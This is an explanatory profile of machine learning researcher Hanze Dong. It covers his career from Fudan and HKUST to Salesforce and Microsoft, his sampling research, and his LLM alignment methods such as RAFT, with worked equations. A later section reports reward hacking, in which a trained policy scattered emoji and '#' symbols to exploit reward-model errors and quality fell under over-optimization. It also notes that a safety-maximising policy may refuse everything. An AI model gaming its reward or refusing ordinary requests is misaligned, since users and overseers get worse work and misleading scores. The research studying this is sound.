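# Hanze Dong: his path from a mathematics PhD at HKUST to Salesforce AI Research and Microsoft

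## Who is Hanze Dong, and where has he studied and worked?

Hanze Dong is a machine learning researcher at Microsoft. He studied mathematics at Fudan University in Shanghai and then at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST), and worked at Salesforce AI Research before he joined Microsoft's research team in Singapore. Much of his recent work is on aligning large language models, which means making them behave as people intend. His best-known method, RAFT (Reward rAnked FineTuning), trains a model on the best of several answers it has produced. He also co-wrote an openly published recipe for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind assistants such as ChatGPT. An older line of his work is on sampling, which means drawing random points from a probability distribution, often one whose formula is only partly known.

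### From Fudan to Microsoft

On his homepage, Dong lists a bronze medal in the 2014 Chinese Physics Olympiad, a first prize in a national undergraduate physics tournament in 2016, a BSc in mathematics from Fudan, and the university's outstanding graduate award for 2019. The earliest item in *Hanze Dong*, his entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, is a preprint from October 2018, before he graduated. It is about zero-shot learning, where a classifier has to recognise categories it never saw in training.

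His first paper with Tong Zhang, a theoretical study of neural networks, followed in October 2019. Zhang became his doctoral supervisor at HKUST. Dong most likely started the PhD in autumn 2019, straight after Fudan, since his HKUST teaching record begins in spring 2020, but none of his public profiles includes the start date. He taught calculus, applied statistics and a course on optimization for machine learning, and lists the university's best teaching assistant award for 2020, 2021 and 2022.

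The thesis is titled *Generative Modeling and Unnormalized Sampling in Machine Learning*. HKUST's notice of the defence, *PHD in Mathematics* (2023), gives the date as 30 November 2023, and the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Hanze Dong* entry lists Zhang as the only adviser. By then Dong had spent most of a year on language models, having moved to the subject as a doctoral student, before he had a job in industry. He and his co-authors released LMFlow, a toolkit for fine-tuning language models, in March 2023 and RAFT in April.

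His start date at Salesforce is also missing from the public record. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), first released in May 2024, gives his affiliation as Salesforce AI Research, and four of his co-authors worked there, so he probably joined in the first months after the defence. He was still writing with the same people in April 2025, the date of *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, the last of their joint papers that dblp lists.

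By October 2025, Dong had moved to Microsoft Research. *Reinforce-Ada* (Xiong, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a paper on reinforcement learning for reasoning, lists him there with a Microsoft email address. He therefore changed employers between about April and October 2025, allowing for the usual delay between doing the work and posting the paper.

Microsoft lists him as a senior researcher interested in training and inference algorithms for language models, reinforcement learning, sampling methods and the theory of generative models. ScaleML's short profile, *Hanze Dong*, adds that he is a founding member of the Singapore research team. That team is presumably part of Microsoft Research Asia – Singapore, where Xinxing Xu, a co-author of *Reinforce-Ada*, was a principal researcher in July 2025 (Microsoft Research, 2025).

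Dong's homepage still names Salesforce as his employer, but it is out of date. Its newest news item is from January 2025, before he moved to Microsoft. The most recent evidence is the editorial board list of the Journal of Machine Learning Research, one of the field's main journals. As of December 2026, it lists Dong at Microsoft Research and as one of the journal's four managing editors. He seems to have held that post before he changed jobs, since his homepage mentions it too. Zhang is one of the journal's two editors-in-chief, and another managing editor, Rui Pan, worked with Dong on both LMFlow and RAFT.

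### The people he works with

Dong's most important collaborator is Tong Zhang, a professor at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Zhang has a PhD in computer science from Stanford, worked at IBM, Yahoo, Google, Baidu and Tencent, and previously held professorships at Rutgers and HKUST. He co-authored 17 of the 25 journal and conference papers that dblp listed for Dong in May 2025. Those 17 papers cover nearly everything Dong has worked on, from neural network theory to sampling to RLHF. The two kept working together after Dong's PhD, on *RLHF Workflow* while Dong was at Salesforce and on *Reinforce-Ada* while he was at Microsoft. Zhang's position at Illinois also explains the number of Illinois students among Dong's later co-authors.

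Wei Xiong is the most important of those students. According to his CV, he earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics from the University of Science and Technology of China in 2021 and a master's in mathematics from HKUST in 2023, with Zhang as his adviser, then began a PhD at Illinois in August 2023 under Zhang and the reinforcement learning theorist Nan Jiang. He has also been a student researcher at Google DeepMind since May 2024. ScaleML's *Wei Xiong* listed him as a final-year PhD student in late 2025, and there is no record of a later post. Before turning to language models, Xiong worked on reinforcement learning theory and Dong on sampling and generative modeling. Their joint work since 2023 includes RAFT, LMFlow, a theoretical account of RLHF, *RLHF Workflow* and *Reinforce-Ada*. Xiong describes himself as the initiator and organiser of RLHFlow, the open-source project that grew up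 around the recipe, and says he was responsible for the RLHF part of LMFlow.

Shizhe Diao was first author on LMFlow and contributed to RAFT. Diao and Dong had earlier shared first authorship on a 2022 preprint about normalizing flows, a type of generative model. They also worked together on DetGPT, a system that finds objects in images by reasoning about a request.

Dong has worked on sampling with a different group of collaborators. He published four conference papers on the subject in 2024, all with Xunpeng Huang as first author and Zhang and Yi-An Ma among the co-authors. One won the best paper award at a workshop of that year's International Conference on Machine Learning. Dong was at Salesforce when these papers appeared, so he kept up the mathematics after taking a job in industry.

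At Salesforce, his regular co-authors were Caiming Xiong (a different person from Wei Xiong) and Doyen Sahoo. Both co-wrote six of his papers from 2024 and 2025, including *RLHF Workflow* and work on reducing the memory a model needs for long texts, making its reasoning more reliable and generating answers faster. Bo Pang, also of Salesforce, and Haoxiang Wang, then a doctoral student at Illinois, worked on *RLHF Workflow* too. Pang later wrote with Dong about long chains of reasoning. Wang finished his doctorate in 2024, joined NVIDIA Research and became a core contributor to Cosmos, NVIDIA's family of open models for machines that act in the physical world.

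### Who did what

Dong's name comes first on both RAFT and *RLHF Workflow*, but that does not mark him as the main contributor. On his homepage, Xiong marks both papers with a symbol and explains that rock-paper-scissors decided the author order. His CV defines the same symbol as "random/alphabetical order". Xiong's student page at HKUST stars both his name and Dong's on RAFT to indicate "equal contribution or alphabetical order". All three explanations fit RAFT, since D comes before X, and none implies that Dong did more of the work than Xiong. Alphabetical order does not explain *RLHF Workflow*, where the sequence is Dong, Xiong, Pang, Wang and a footnote describes it as random.

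Dong also shares credit on his other papers. He is listed third of three equal contributors to LMFlow and fourth of four to *Reinforce-Ada*, though he is also one of the latter's two corresponding authors.

An appendix to *RLHF Workflow* lists what each person did, which is more informative than author order. It credits Dong with the first demonstration that iterative DPO could reach state-of-the-art results. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and the iterative version repeats this with fresh responses each round. Dong also delivered one of the project's main products, a released reward model (a model that scores responses), and supplied the preference data for its final version. He wrote development code, ran many of the training and tuning experiments, evaluated the reward models and chatbots, and contributed to the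 writing and the public code.

Xiong started and organised the project and wrote the initial code for online iterative DPO and the code for the reward model. He is the only one of the four whose entry reads simply "wrote the paper". Pang ran most of the final experiments and delivered the released chatbot. Wang started the code for a second kind of scorer, which compares two responses side by side, and assembled the prompts. The senior authors, including Zhang, Sahoo and Caiming Xiong, supervised and provided computing power.

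Authors write such statements about themselves, and these overlap. For instance, Dong and Pang each wrote a development version of the training code. Still, the statements indicate fairly clearly that Dong showed early on that the method worked and then built the scorer it depended on, while Xiong did the organising.

### The basic ideas behind the alignment papers

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. All later training is called post-training, and it makes the model helpful, safe or better at reasoning. For example, if someone types "How do I get red wine out of a white shirt?", a model trained only to predict text may well respond with three more laundry questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training usually starts by training the model to imitate many examples of good answers.

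At this point researchers think of the model as a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. Suppose the wine question has only two possible responses. Response A is advice to blot the stain and rinse it in cold water, and response B is "Buy a new shirt." The policy gives A a probability of 20% and B a probability of 80%.

RLHF is a way to shift those probabilities towards what people prefer. People are poor at giving an answer a mark out of ten, as Dong and colleagues point out, and much better at choosing between two. So raters make a large number of such choices, and a reward model learns to give each response a score that accounts for them. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that only the difference between two scores matters:

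$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, a rater should pick A about 73% of the time. If their scores are equal, the rater should pick A half the time.

The obvious next move is to train the policy to earn the highest score it can. That is risky, because the reward model is only an approximation of human judgement, and a policy that chases the score too hard may end up with strange text that happens to score well. The standard objective therefore includes a brake:

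$$J(\pi) = \text{average reward} - \eta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\pi_0$ is the policy it started from. The last term is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the logarithm of the ratio between a response's new and old probabilities, averaged over the responses that the new policy gives. It is zero when the two policies are the same. The number $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from $\pi_0$.

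This objective has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies each response's old probability by $e^{r/\eta}$, where $r$ is the reward, and then divides by a constant $Z$ so that the probabilities add up to one:

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\eta}$$

With $\eta = 1$, the sensible advice about the shirt rises from 20% to about 40%, and the KL divergence from the starting policy is 0.11. Lowering the penalty to $\eta = 0.25$ raises the sensible advice to 93%, with a divergence of about 1.27. A low penalty lets the policy follow the reward model almost without restriction, which is fine as long as the reward model is right.

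Early RLHF usually used proximal policy optimization (PPO) to approximate this solution. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes the responses that did better than expected a little more likely, in steps small enough to keep training stable. Dong and colleagues count four large models that must be in memory at once: the policy, a "critic" that predicts how much reward to expect, the reward model, and the starting policy for the KL term. PPO also needs extensive tuning, which open-source projects rarely have the resources to do. RAFT and iterative DPO are both attempts to get much of the benefit with simpler methods.

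In the shirt example, the constant $Z$ is a sum of two numbers. For a real model, it is a sum over every text the model could write, which no computer can calculate. One can work out how much more likely the ideal policy makes one response than another, but not the actual probability of either. The "unnormalized sampling" in Dong's thesis title means drawing samples from such a distribution, and he was working on it before he turned to language models.

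## What is his work on sampling and variational inference?

Dong's early research covered several loosely related subjects. At Fudan he worked mostly on zero-shot recognition. At HKUST he co-wrote papers on distributed optimization, where many machines train one model and compress the messages they send each other, and on overparameterized neural networks, which have far more parameters than they need to fit their training data. He was also co-first author of *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization*, an oral presentation at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2022. The paper is about training models to rely on patterns that still hold in data from a new environment. Sampling became one of the main subjects of his PhD.

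### Why sampling is hard

A sampling problem starts with a density of the form

$$p_*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,e^{-f(x)}$$

As with the ideal policy in RLHF, the constant $Z$ is impractical to compute, but a computer can evaluate $f$ and its gradient at any point. Such densities are common in Bayesian statistics, where $Z$ is an integral over all possible parameter values. The task is to draw samples from $p_*$ with as few evaluations of $f$ and its gradient as possible.

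The usual method is Langevin dynamics. It starts from an arbitrary point and repeats one step:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \eta\,\nabla f(x_k) + \sqrt{2\eta}\;\xi_k$$

Here $\eta$ is a small step size and $\xi_k$ is fresh Gaussian noise. The gradient term moves the point towards higher density, and the noise keeps it from settling at a peak. The constant $Z$ drops out because the gradient of $\ln p_*$ is $-\nabla f$. After enough steps, the points follow $p_*$ closely.

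"Enough" can be a very large number. Suppose a density on the line has two bell-shaped peaks of variance 1, one at −5 with 90% of the probability and one at 5 with the other 10%. The density in the valley between them is about 400,000 times lower than at the left peak, so a point on one side almost never crosses to the other. The gradient near each peak barely depends on how the probability is split between them. If the points start from a standard normal distribution around zero, about six in ten end up on the left instead of nine in ten, and the error persists for a very long time.

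In *Reverse Diffusion Monte Carlo*, Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023) cite a result that the number of steps conventional samplers need for two such peaks at distance $y$ grows at least like $e^{y^2/8}$. This expression is about 270,000 for the distance of 10 in this example and about $5 \times 10^{21}$ for a distance of 20.

Theorists usually measure the difficulty by the target's log-Sobolev constant. When this constant is large, Langevin dynamics quickly reduces the KL divergence to the target. The constant is moderate for a single round peak and exponentially small for well-separated peaks. Much of Dong's sampling work deals with cases where it is small, but his first major paper on the subject still relied on the constant.

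### Moving a cloud of particles

Variational inference approximates a hard distribution with the closest member of an easier family, without using random walks. This is fast but leaves an error if the family is too simple. Particle-based variational inference uses a cloud of points as the approximation and moves the whole cloud towards the target distribution. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022) proposed a new way to choose the direction of movement. Their paper, *Particle-based Variational Inference with Preconditioned Functional Gradient Flow*, appeared in 2023 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference.

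Suppose every particle at position $x$ moves with velocity $g(x)$, and $p_t$ is the distribution of the cloud at time $t$. The KL divergence from the target then changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t\,\|\,p_*) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_t}\!\left[\nabla\!\cdot g(x) + g(x)^{\top}\nabla \ln p_*(x)\right]$$

The second term in the brackets favours moving towards high density. The first, the divergence of $g$, favours spreading out, which keeps the particles from all piling up on the highest peak. The natural choice of velocity is $\nabla \ln p_* - \nabla \ln p_t$, but there is no formula for $p_t$, only the particles.

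Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD), the most popular earlier method, avoids this problem by restricting $g$ to a space of functions built from a kernel, a fixed formula for how similar two points are. Each particle then moves by a weighted average over all the others, which is easy to calculate. Dong and his co-authors criticized SVGD for three reasons. Kernel functions represent complicated directions poorly in high dimensions, comparing every pair among $n$ particles takes $n^2$ operations, and the usual kernels perform badly even on simple targets. With the common Gaussian kernel, for example, particles in low-density regions hardly move.

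Their method, preconditioned functional gradient flow (PFG), replaces the kernel space with a neural network $f_\theta$. The network learns to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_t}\!\left[-\nabla\!\cdot f_\theta(x) - f_\theta(x)^{\top}\nabla\ln p_*(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, f_\theta(x)^{\top} H f_\theta(x)\right]$$

The first two terms are the rate of change from before, and the last one keeps the velocities from growing without limit. The exact minimiser is $H^{-1}(\nabla\ln p_* - \nabla\ln p_t)$, the natural direction rescaled by a matrix. The formula for $p_t$ does not appear in the loss, so an average over the particles is enough to train the network. The algorithm trains the network for a few steps, moves every particle a short distance along the network's output, and repeats. The computation per round grows in proportion to $n$.

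The matrix $H$, called the "preconditioner", matters when the target is much wider in one direction than another, because a step that suits the narrow direction is then far too small for the wide one. In one example, the target is a Gaussian centred at (20, 20) with variance 100 along one axis and 1 along the other. With the right $H$, the centre of the cloud moves in a straight line to the target. Progress is slow without it, and also for SVGD with the Gaussian kernel.

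Dong and colleagues proved that the KL divergence shrinks exponentially:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t\,\|\,p_*) \le e^{-(1-\epsilon)\mu t/m}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_0\,\|\,p_*)$$

In this bound, $\mu$ is the log-Sobolev constant of the target, $m$ is the largest eigenvalue of $H$, and $\epsilon$ is the network's relative error, which must stay below 1 at all times. The theorem applies to the full distribution $p_t$ in continuous time, so it does not cover a finite set of particles moving in finite steps, and nothing guarantees that training makes $\epsilon$ small enough. For the density with two peaks, $\mu$ is tiny and the bound guarantees almost no progress. This is expected because, without preconditioning, the ideal flow changes the distribution exactly as Langevin dynamics does.

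PFG nevertheless performed well in experiments. In one, each of 100 particles was a complete set of weights for a small neural network, tested on seven standard regression datasets. PFG had a lower average test error than preconditioned versions of SVGD and Langevin dynamics on all seven. The gain was large on the "energy" dataset, where PFG's error was 0.48, against 0.89 for SVGD and 0.99 for Langevin. On "protein" it was 4.51 against 4.55 and 4.59, a difference well within the reported uncertainty. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, SVGD with 100 particles ran out of memory and PFG did not.

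### Running the noise backwards

*Reverse Diffusion Monte Carlo*, which Dong wrote with Xunpeng Huang as equal first authors, uses a different method to sample from distributions with separated peaks. It borrows from diffusion models, the systems behind many image generators. These models add noise to pictures until only noise remains, and train a neural network to undo the process step by step.

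The forward half is simple. After time $t$, a point $x_0$ from the target becomes

$$x_t = e^{-t}x_0 + \sqrt{1-e^{-2t}}\;\xi$$

so it shrinks towards zero while the noise grows. In the two-peak example, the peaks move from ±5 to about ±1.8 at $t=1$ and ±0.7 at $t=2$, by which time they have merged into a single hump. Separation that takes Langevin dynamics an exponentially long time to cross disappears quickly here. Run in reverse, the process splits the hump again and sends the right share to each side.

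Going backwards requires the gradient of the log density, $\nabla \ln p_t$, at every noise level. Researchers in this field call it the score, which has nothing to do with the scores that reward models give. An image generator learns it from millions of pictures, but in a sampling problem there are no examples to learn from. Huang and colleagues instead rewrite the score as an average:

$$\nabla \ln p_t(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x_0\sim q_t(\cdot|x)}\!\left[\frac{e^{-t}x_0 - x}{1-e^{-2t}}\right]$$

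$$q_t(x_0|x) \propto \exp\!\left(-f(x_0) - \frac{\|x-e^{-t}x_0\|^2}{2(1-e^{-2t})}\right)$$

The distribution $q_t$ describes which original points $x_0$ could have produced the noisy point $x$. At $t=1$ and $x=0$ in the example, 90% of the plausible origins are on the left and 10% on the right. Their average is about −3.5, which gives a score of about −1.5 and pushes the point to the left. The algorithm draws points from $q_t$, averages them to estimate the score, takes one small step backwards in time, and repeats. It uses no neural network or training data.

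Drawing from $q_t$ is also a sampling problem. The squared term in the formula makes it easier by pulling samples towards one point. This pull is strong at $t=0.1$ but more than 200 times weaker at $t=2$, so $q_t$ is then nearly the original target with its two peaks. The method therefore moves some of the difficulty into the inner loop.

Huang, Dong and their co-authors had two partial answers. The first is to add only a moderate amount of noise and get the starting points with ordinary Langevin dynamics. In their example with two Gaussians, they stop at $t \approx 0.2$, which cuts the squared distance between the peaks by a third. Because the squared distance appears in an exponent, this greatly reduces the computation in the first stage, though the amount needed is still exponential. The second is to find rough starting points for the inner loop by importance sampling, which draws from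 a simple Gaussian and weights each draw by $e^{-f}$. They note that this can need exponentially many draws in high dimensions.

The convergence theorem has three main assumptions. The score must be smooth at every noise level, changing by at most $L$ times the distance between two points. The target must have a finite second moment, so its tails cannot be too heavy. Each inner distribution $q_t$ must also satisfy a log-Sobolev inequality. The authors proved this inequality for certain heavy-tailed targets and obtained a computational complexity that is polynomial in the dimension $d$, with a power of 18, but still exponential in the accuracy. In low-dimensional tests on mixtures of Gaussians, their sampler kept working as the peaks moved apart, while plain Langevin dynamics failed to converge in the allotted time.

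### Reducing the cost

*Faster Sampling without Isoperimetry via Diffusion-based Monte Carlo* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) addresses this weakness by cutting the noising path into short segments. Dong was the third author, and the paper appeared at COLT, the main conference on learning theory. Within each segment, the algorithm estimates where a noisy point was at the start of that segment, which is much easier than estimating where it was at the very beginning. If each segment is no longer than $\frac{1}{2}\ln\left(1+\frac{1}{2L}\right)$, every distribution of possible starting points has a single well-behaved peak, and Langevin dynamics can sample from it quickly.

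The catch is that these inner problems need the score at the start of the segment, which is also unknown. The algorithm estimates it from the segment before, and so on back to the original density, where the gradient is available exactly. With $M$ for the second moment and $\epsilon$ for the permitted error, the total number of gradient evaluations is roughly

$$\exp\!\left[O\!\left(L^3\ln^3\frac{Ld+M}{\epsilon}\right)\right]$$

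leaving out a very slowly growing factor. The earlier method's cost was exponential in $1/\epsilon$. The new one is quasi-polynomial, which means that it grows faster than any polynomial but slower than an exponential. To get a feel for the difference, set $L$ and the hidden constants to 1 and let the fraction be 1,000. The bound is then about $e^{330}$, where exponential growth would give $e^{1000}$. That is an enormous theoretical improvement, and neither number is of any use to someone with a computer.

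The two-peak example has the same problem: $L$ is 24, so a segment can be at most about 0.01 long, and reaching $t=2$ takes nearly 200 levels of recursion. Huang and colleagues ran their experiment on a two-dimensional mixture with six peaks, using two segments, with one sample and one inner step for each estimate. This covered most of the peaks but spread the points too widely, which they fixed by switching to plain Langevin dynamics for the last ten steps. The method is sensible, but the theorem does not apply to it.

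The 2024 paper describes its conditions as very mild and remarks that smoothness of the target alone would be enough with a more careful analysis. He and Zhang (2025), in *On the query complexity of sampling from non-log-concave distributions*, showed that this is not enough to sample with a similar number of queries, because any algorithm would then need a number of queries exponential in the dimension on some targets. They also constructed smooth densities that become very rough once noise is added. The theorem for the recursive method still holds, but it covers a narrower class of targets than the original description suggests.

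In *Improved sampling algorithms and functional inequalities for non-log-concave distributions* (2025), He, Shao and colleagues improved on the bound for that class. Their algorithm alternates between adding noise to a point and drawing a plausible original for the noisy point. The computation it requires is polynomial in $d$ and $1/\epsilon$ when $L$ is bounded, and they concluded that the recursion is unnecessary. $L$ still appears in the exponent, so a target like the two-peak density still requires a lot of computation in the worst case.

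### Practical tests and a later variant

Practical evidence from outside the group is less favourable. Vacher, Chehab and Korba (2025), in *Sampling from multi-modal distributions with polynomial query complexity in fixed dimension*, tried the original reverse diffusion method on 16 Gaussian peaks scattered over a large square. It took more than an hour and still missed some. Their version, which estimates the score by weighting simple Gaussian draws, found all 16 in about a minute. The comparison is a little harsh on the original method, since they started its inner loop from a standard Gaussian and left out the importance sampling that Huang and Dong had recommended. The number of queries their version needs is also polynomial only if the dimension stays fixed.

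The nested loops are a problem wherever a single evaluation of $f$ takes a lot of computation. *Diffusive Gibbs Sampling* (2024) gives the example of molecular simulation, where each evaluation computes the energy of a whole arrangement of atoms. Batista, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *A New Perspective on Reverse Diffusion for Monte Carlo Sampling*, are concerned instead that stepping backwards through time in finite steps may be unstable, because nobody knows in advance how the score of a new target will behave. Their samplers use the same reverse process without estimating the score or dividing time into steps.

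Dong's later work has turned towards making trained diffusion models faster. *Almost Linear Convergence under Minimal Score Assumptions* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which Dong co-authored, introduced Quantized Transition Diffusion. The method divides space into small cells, gives each cell a binary code, and adds noise by flipping bits. Flipping one bit can move a point across the space, whereas ordinary noise moves it only a short distance at a time. The number of score evaluations grows like $d\ln^2(d/\epsilon)$, compared with about $d/\epsilon$ for the standard method, so high accuracy requires much less computation. However, the result assumes a neural network that has already learned the noisy distributions well from data, which someone with only a formula for the density does not have.

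## How did he move into language model alignment?

Dong moved into language models in spring 2023, along with much of Tong Zhang's group at HKUST. Meta had just given researchers access to the weights of LLaMA, its family of language models, so a university lab could now train a capable model. The group released LMFlow in March and RAFT in April, and all seven people who wrote the LMFlow paper also worked on RAFT.

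### A toolkit for small budgets

LMFlow is software for adapting an existing language model to a particular use. *LMFlow* (Diao, Pan and colleagues, 2023) divides the work into four possible stages: training on raw text from a field such as medicine, training on a specific task such as summarization, training on instructions with good answers, and RLHF. Wei Xiong built the RLHF part, and LMFlow comes with RAFT as its alignment method.

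The main attraction was low cost. The toolkit supports low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves a lot of memory by freezing the model's weights and training small added matrices. According to Diao and colleagues, one Nvidia 3090 graphics card could train a medical version of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA "comparable to ChatGPT" in five hours. The comparison is a little generous. Their 33-billion-parameter version averaged 58.5% on three medical benchmarks against ChatGPT's 55.2%, but it had trained on questions from two of them. On the third, ChatGPT led by 57.0% to 51.3%.

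Still, LMFlow was popular. It has more than 8,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Dong, and it won the Best Demo award at NAACL 2024, a major language technology conference.

### How RAFT works

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, repeat three steps:

1. The current model writes K responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. A reward model scores the responses, and the algorithm keeps the best one for each prompt.
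3. The model trains on the kept responses, just as it would on good answers written by people.

The next round starts from the improved model, and the process continues until the reward levels off. Here is an invented round with two prompts and K = 4:

| Prompt | Scores of the four responses | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| How do I get red wine out of a white shirt? | 0.4, 1.9, −0.6, 1.1 | 1.9 |
| What is a mortgage? | 3.1, 2.2, 2.7, 3.4 | 3.4 |

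The eight responses average about 1.8, and the two that RAFT keeps average 2.65. Training on those two makes similar responses more likely, so the average should be higher in the next round.

RAFT drops the mortgage response that scored 3.1, even though that score is higher than any response about the wine received. The reward model learned from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, so a 3.1 for one prompt and a 1.9 for another are not really comparable. Adding 10 to all the mortgage scores would not change which responses RAFT keeps.

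The group wanted to avoid PPO's instability and its need to hold four models in memory. RAFT trains the way supervised fine-tuning does, which is more stable. It also separates text generation, scoring and training, so it can load one model at a time. Dong and his colleagues had a machine with eight 48-gigabyte graphics cards. It ran out of memory when they tried PPO with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, but it could run RAFT with a 13-billion-parameter one.

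The separation also lets one model learn from another's responses. GPT-Neo-2.7B, a smaller model, reached a reward of 0.739 when trained on LLaMA-7B's best responses and only 0.210 when trained on its own. The group also used RAFT to restore Stable Diffusion's ability to make small pictures, which took 8.4 minutes of training. DDPO, a reinforcement learning method designed for diffusion models, took 415 minutes to get similar results.

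A larger K gives the model better responses to learn from, but the gains shrink. If all rewards lie in a range of width $B$, the expected reward of the best of K responses satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i\le K} r(x,y_i)\Big] \le \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] + B\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln K}$$

Going from 8 responses to 32 means generating four times as much text, but it raises the last term by only 29%. The gain is small because the 32nd response has a 1 in 32 chance of beating the 31 before it. In the group's tests, the final reward was 2.180 with K = 8, 2.251 with K = 16 and 2.329 with K = 32. Each doubling added about the same amount, so the gain per extra response roughly halved. This is a good reason to run several rounds with a moderate K instead of one round with a very large K, since each new round draws from a better model.

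### The 2023 experiment

The main experiment used LLaMA-7B and HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two responses. The group first fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the chosen responses, then trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the comparisons, which matched the human choice in about 75% of validation comparisons. PPO and RAFT started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same reward model.

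| Model | Mean reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.772 | 3.781 |
| PPO, KL penalty 0.1 | 2.077 | 4.156 |
| PPO, KL penalty 0.05 | 2.16 | 4.469 |
| RAFT, K = 8 | 2.143 | 3.921 |
| RAFT, K = 32 | 2.294 | 4.031 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, in this case the chosen responses in held-out data, so lower is better. RAFT with K = 32 had the highest reward and raised perplexity less than PPO did. With K = 8, its reward was about the same as PPO's. RAFT was also faster, taking 5 to 7 hours depending on K, compared with 8.7 hours for the fastest PPO run.

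Seven people compared responses to 100 test prompts without knowing which model had written them. They preferred RAFT with K = 32 to the first PPO model by 66 to 14, with 20 ties. They preferred it to the second PPO model by 44 to 32, with 24 ties, a gap that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 favoured RAFT by about two to one in both comparisons. RAFT's responses were about 20% longer than those of the first PPO model, which may have helped it with both the human judges and GPT-4.

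The comparison had two important weaknesses. PPO trained only LoRA matrices because of the memory problem, while RAFT trained the full model. The experiment therefore shows that RAFT was the better choice on that machine, but not that it would beat a full PPO run on a larger one. The reward model used in training also produced the scores in the table, so a policy that had learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes would score well too. The human comparisons are therefore better evidence.

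### How new was it?

Earlier methods had used the same basic loop of generating, selecting and training. In 2017, Thomas Anthony and colleagues introduced expert iteration for the board game Hex. A search procedure finds better moves than a neural network would choose alone, the network learns to imitate them, and the improved network then guides the next search. STaR, published by Eric Zelikman and colleagues in 2022, is closer to RAFT. A language model writes out its reasoning on questions with known answers, trains on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and repeats the process. Dong and colleagues cite neither method. RAFT differs from STaR mainly in using a learned reward model, which can rank responses to open-ended requests that have no correct answer.

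They discuss best-of-K, which earlier researchers had used to improve a finished model's answers. It is simple and works well, but it requires generating K responses to every user request. RAFT moves this extra computation into training, though some of the benefit is lost. Picking the best of 32 responses from the starting model gave a reward of 3.43, compared with 2.294 for a single response from the finished RAFT model. The sampling settings differed, but the gap is large.

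*RRHF* (2023), by Zheng Yuan and colleagues, appeared in the same month as *RAFT* and also trains a model on high-scoring responses. *RAFT* describes it as independent work in a similar spirit, but emphasises that RRHF collects responses from many sources, whereas RAFT concentrates on fresh ones from the model being trained.

Meta used the same kind of training for Llama 2 in July 2023, under the name "rejection sampling". In a later paper, Dong, Xiong and their co-authors mention this as an application of RAFT. Meta's use is good evidence that the method was useful at a much larger scale, though Meta could have arrived at it without RAFT, since the method had many precursors. RAFT's main contribution was to show that a very simple version of an old idea could compete with PPO for general alignment, and to provide code others could run.

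### Does inspecting the data prevent reward hacking?

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Dong and colleagues argue that RAFT makes this easier to control because researchers can look at the selected responses before the model trains on them.

In one of the group's early runs, for example, the reward model wrongly gave higher scores to responses with emoji and the "#" symbol, and the policy soon put both in random places in its text. The group noticed because the variety of the selected responses fell quickly, and solved the problem by cleaning up or deleting the affected responses.

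They also tested for over-optimization, with less encouraging results. They treated the 3-billion-parameter reward model as the true measure of quality and trained policies against two smaller, less accurate ones. Under both RAFT and PPO, true quality rose at first and later fell, even as the score from the smaller reward model kept rising or levelled off. With the smallest reward model, RAFT reached a higher peak than PPO but then declined significantly. The group advised stopping training early.

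Inspection therefore seems useful against crude hacks such as stray emoji, which anyone can spot. It is much harder to notice that the selected responses are getting slightly worse while their scores go up. Researchers can read PPO's responses too, but RAFT also lets them delete bad responses before the next training step, and that is most of its advantage.

There is better evidence that RAFT tolerates random errors in the scores. When the group added noise to the rewards, PPO learned more slowly and ended with a lower true reward, while RAFT was more stable. An error that shifts all the scores for one prompt equally does not affect RAFT.

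### Alignment as a sampling problem

In its basic form, RAFT is designed to produce a policy that always gives the highest-scoring response. In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Xiong, Dong and colleagues object to this goal because such a policy has no variety, and one that only maximises a safety score may refuse to answer anything. They instead analyse the objective with the KL penalty, which was optional in RAFT. The paper was published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2024.

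As in the shirt example, the best policy is the initial one reweighted by $e^{r/\eta}$. This is called a Gibbs distribution, which is why Dong named the paper "Gibbs sampling from human feedback". Suppose two answers are equally likely at first and have rewards of 1 and 0. The better answer's probability rises to $e/(e+1)$, or about 0.73, with $\eta = 1$, to about 0.88 with $\eta = 0.5$, and to more than 0.9999 with $\eta = 0.1$, the value in the paper's experiments.

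For a single prompt, a little algebra turns the objective into

$$J(\pi) = \eta\ln Z - \eta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

where $\pi^*$ is the Gibbs policy and $Z$ is its constant. The first term is the same for every policy, so maximising $J$ means getting as close as possible to $\pi^*$ in KL divergence. This is variational inference with a language model as the approximating family. The target also has the form $e^{-f}/Z$ from Dong's sampling papers, with $f = -\ln\pi_0 - r/\eta$. His earlier algorithms do not carry over directly, because they follow gradients through continuous space and text is made of discrete tokens.

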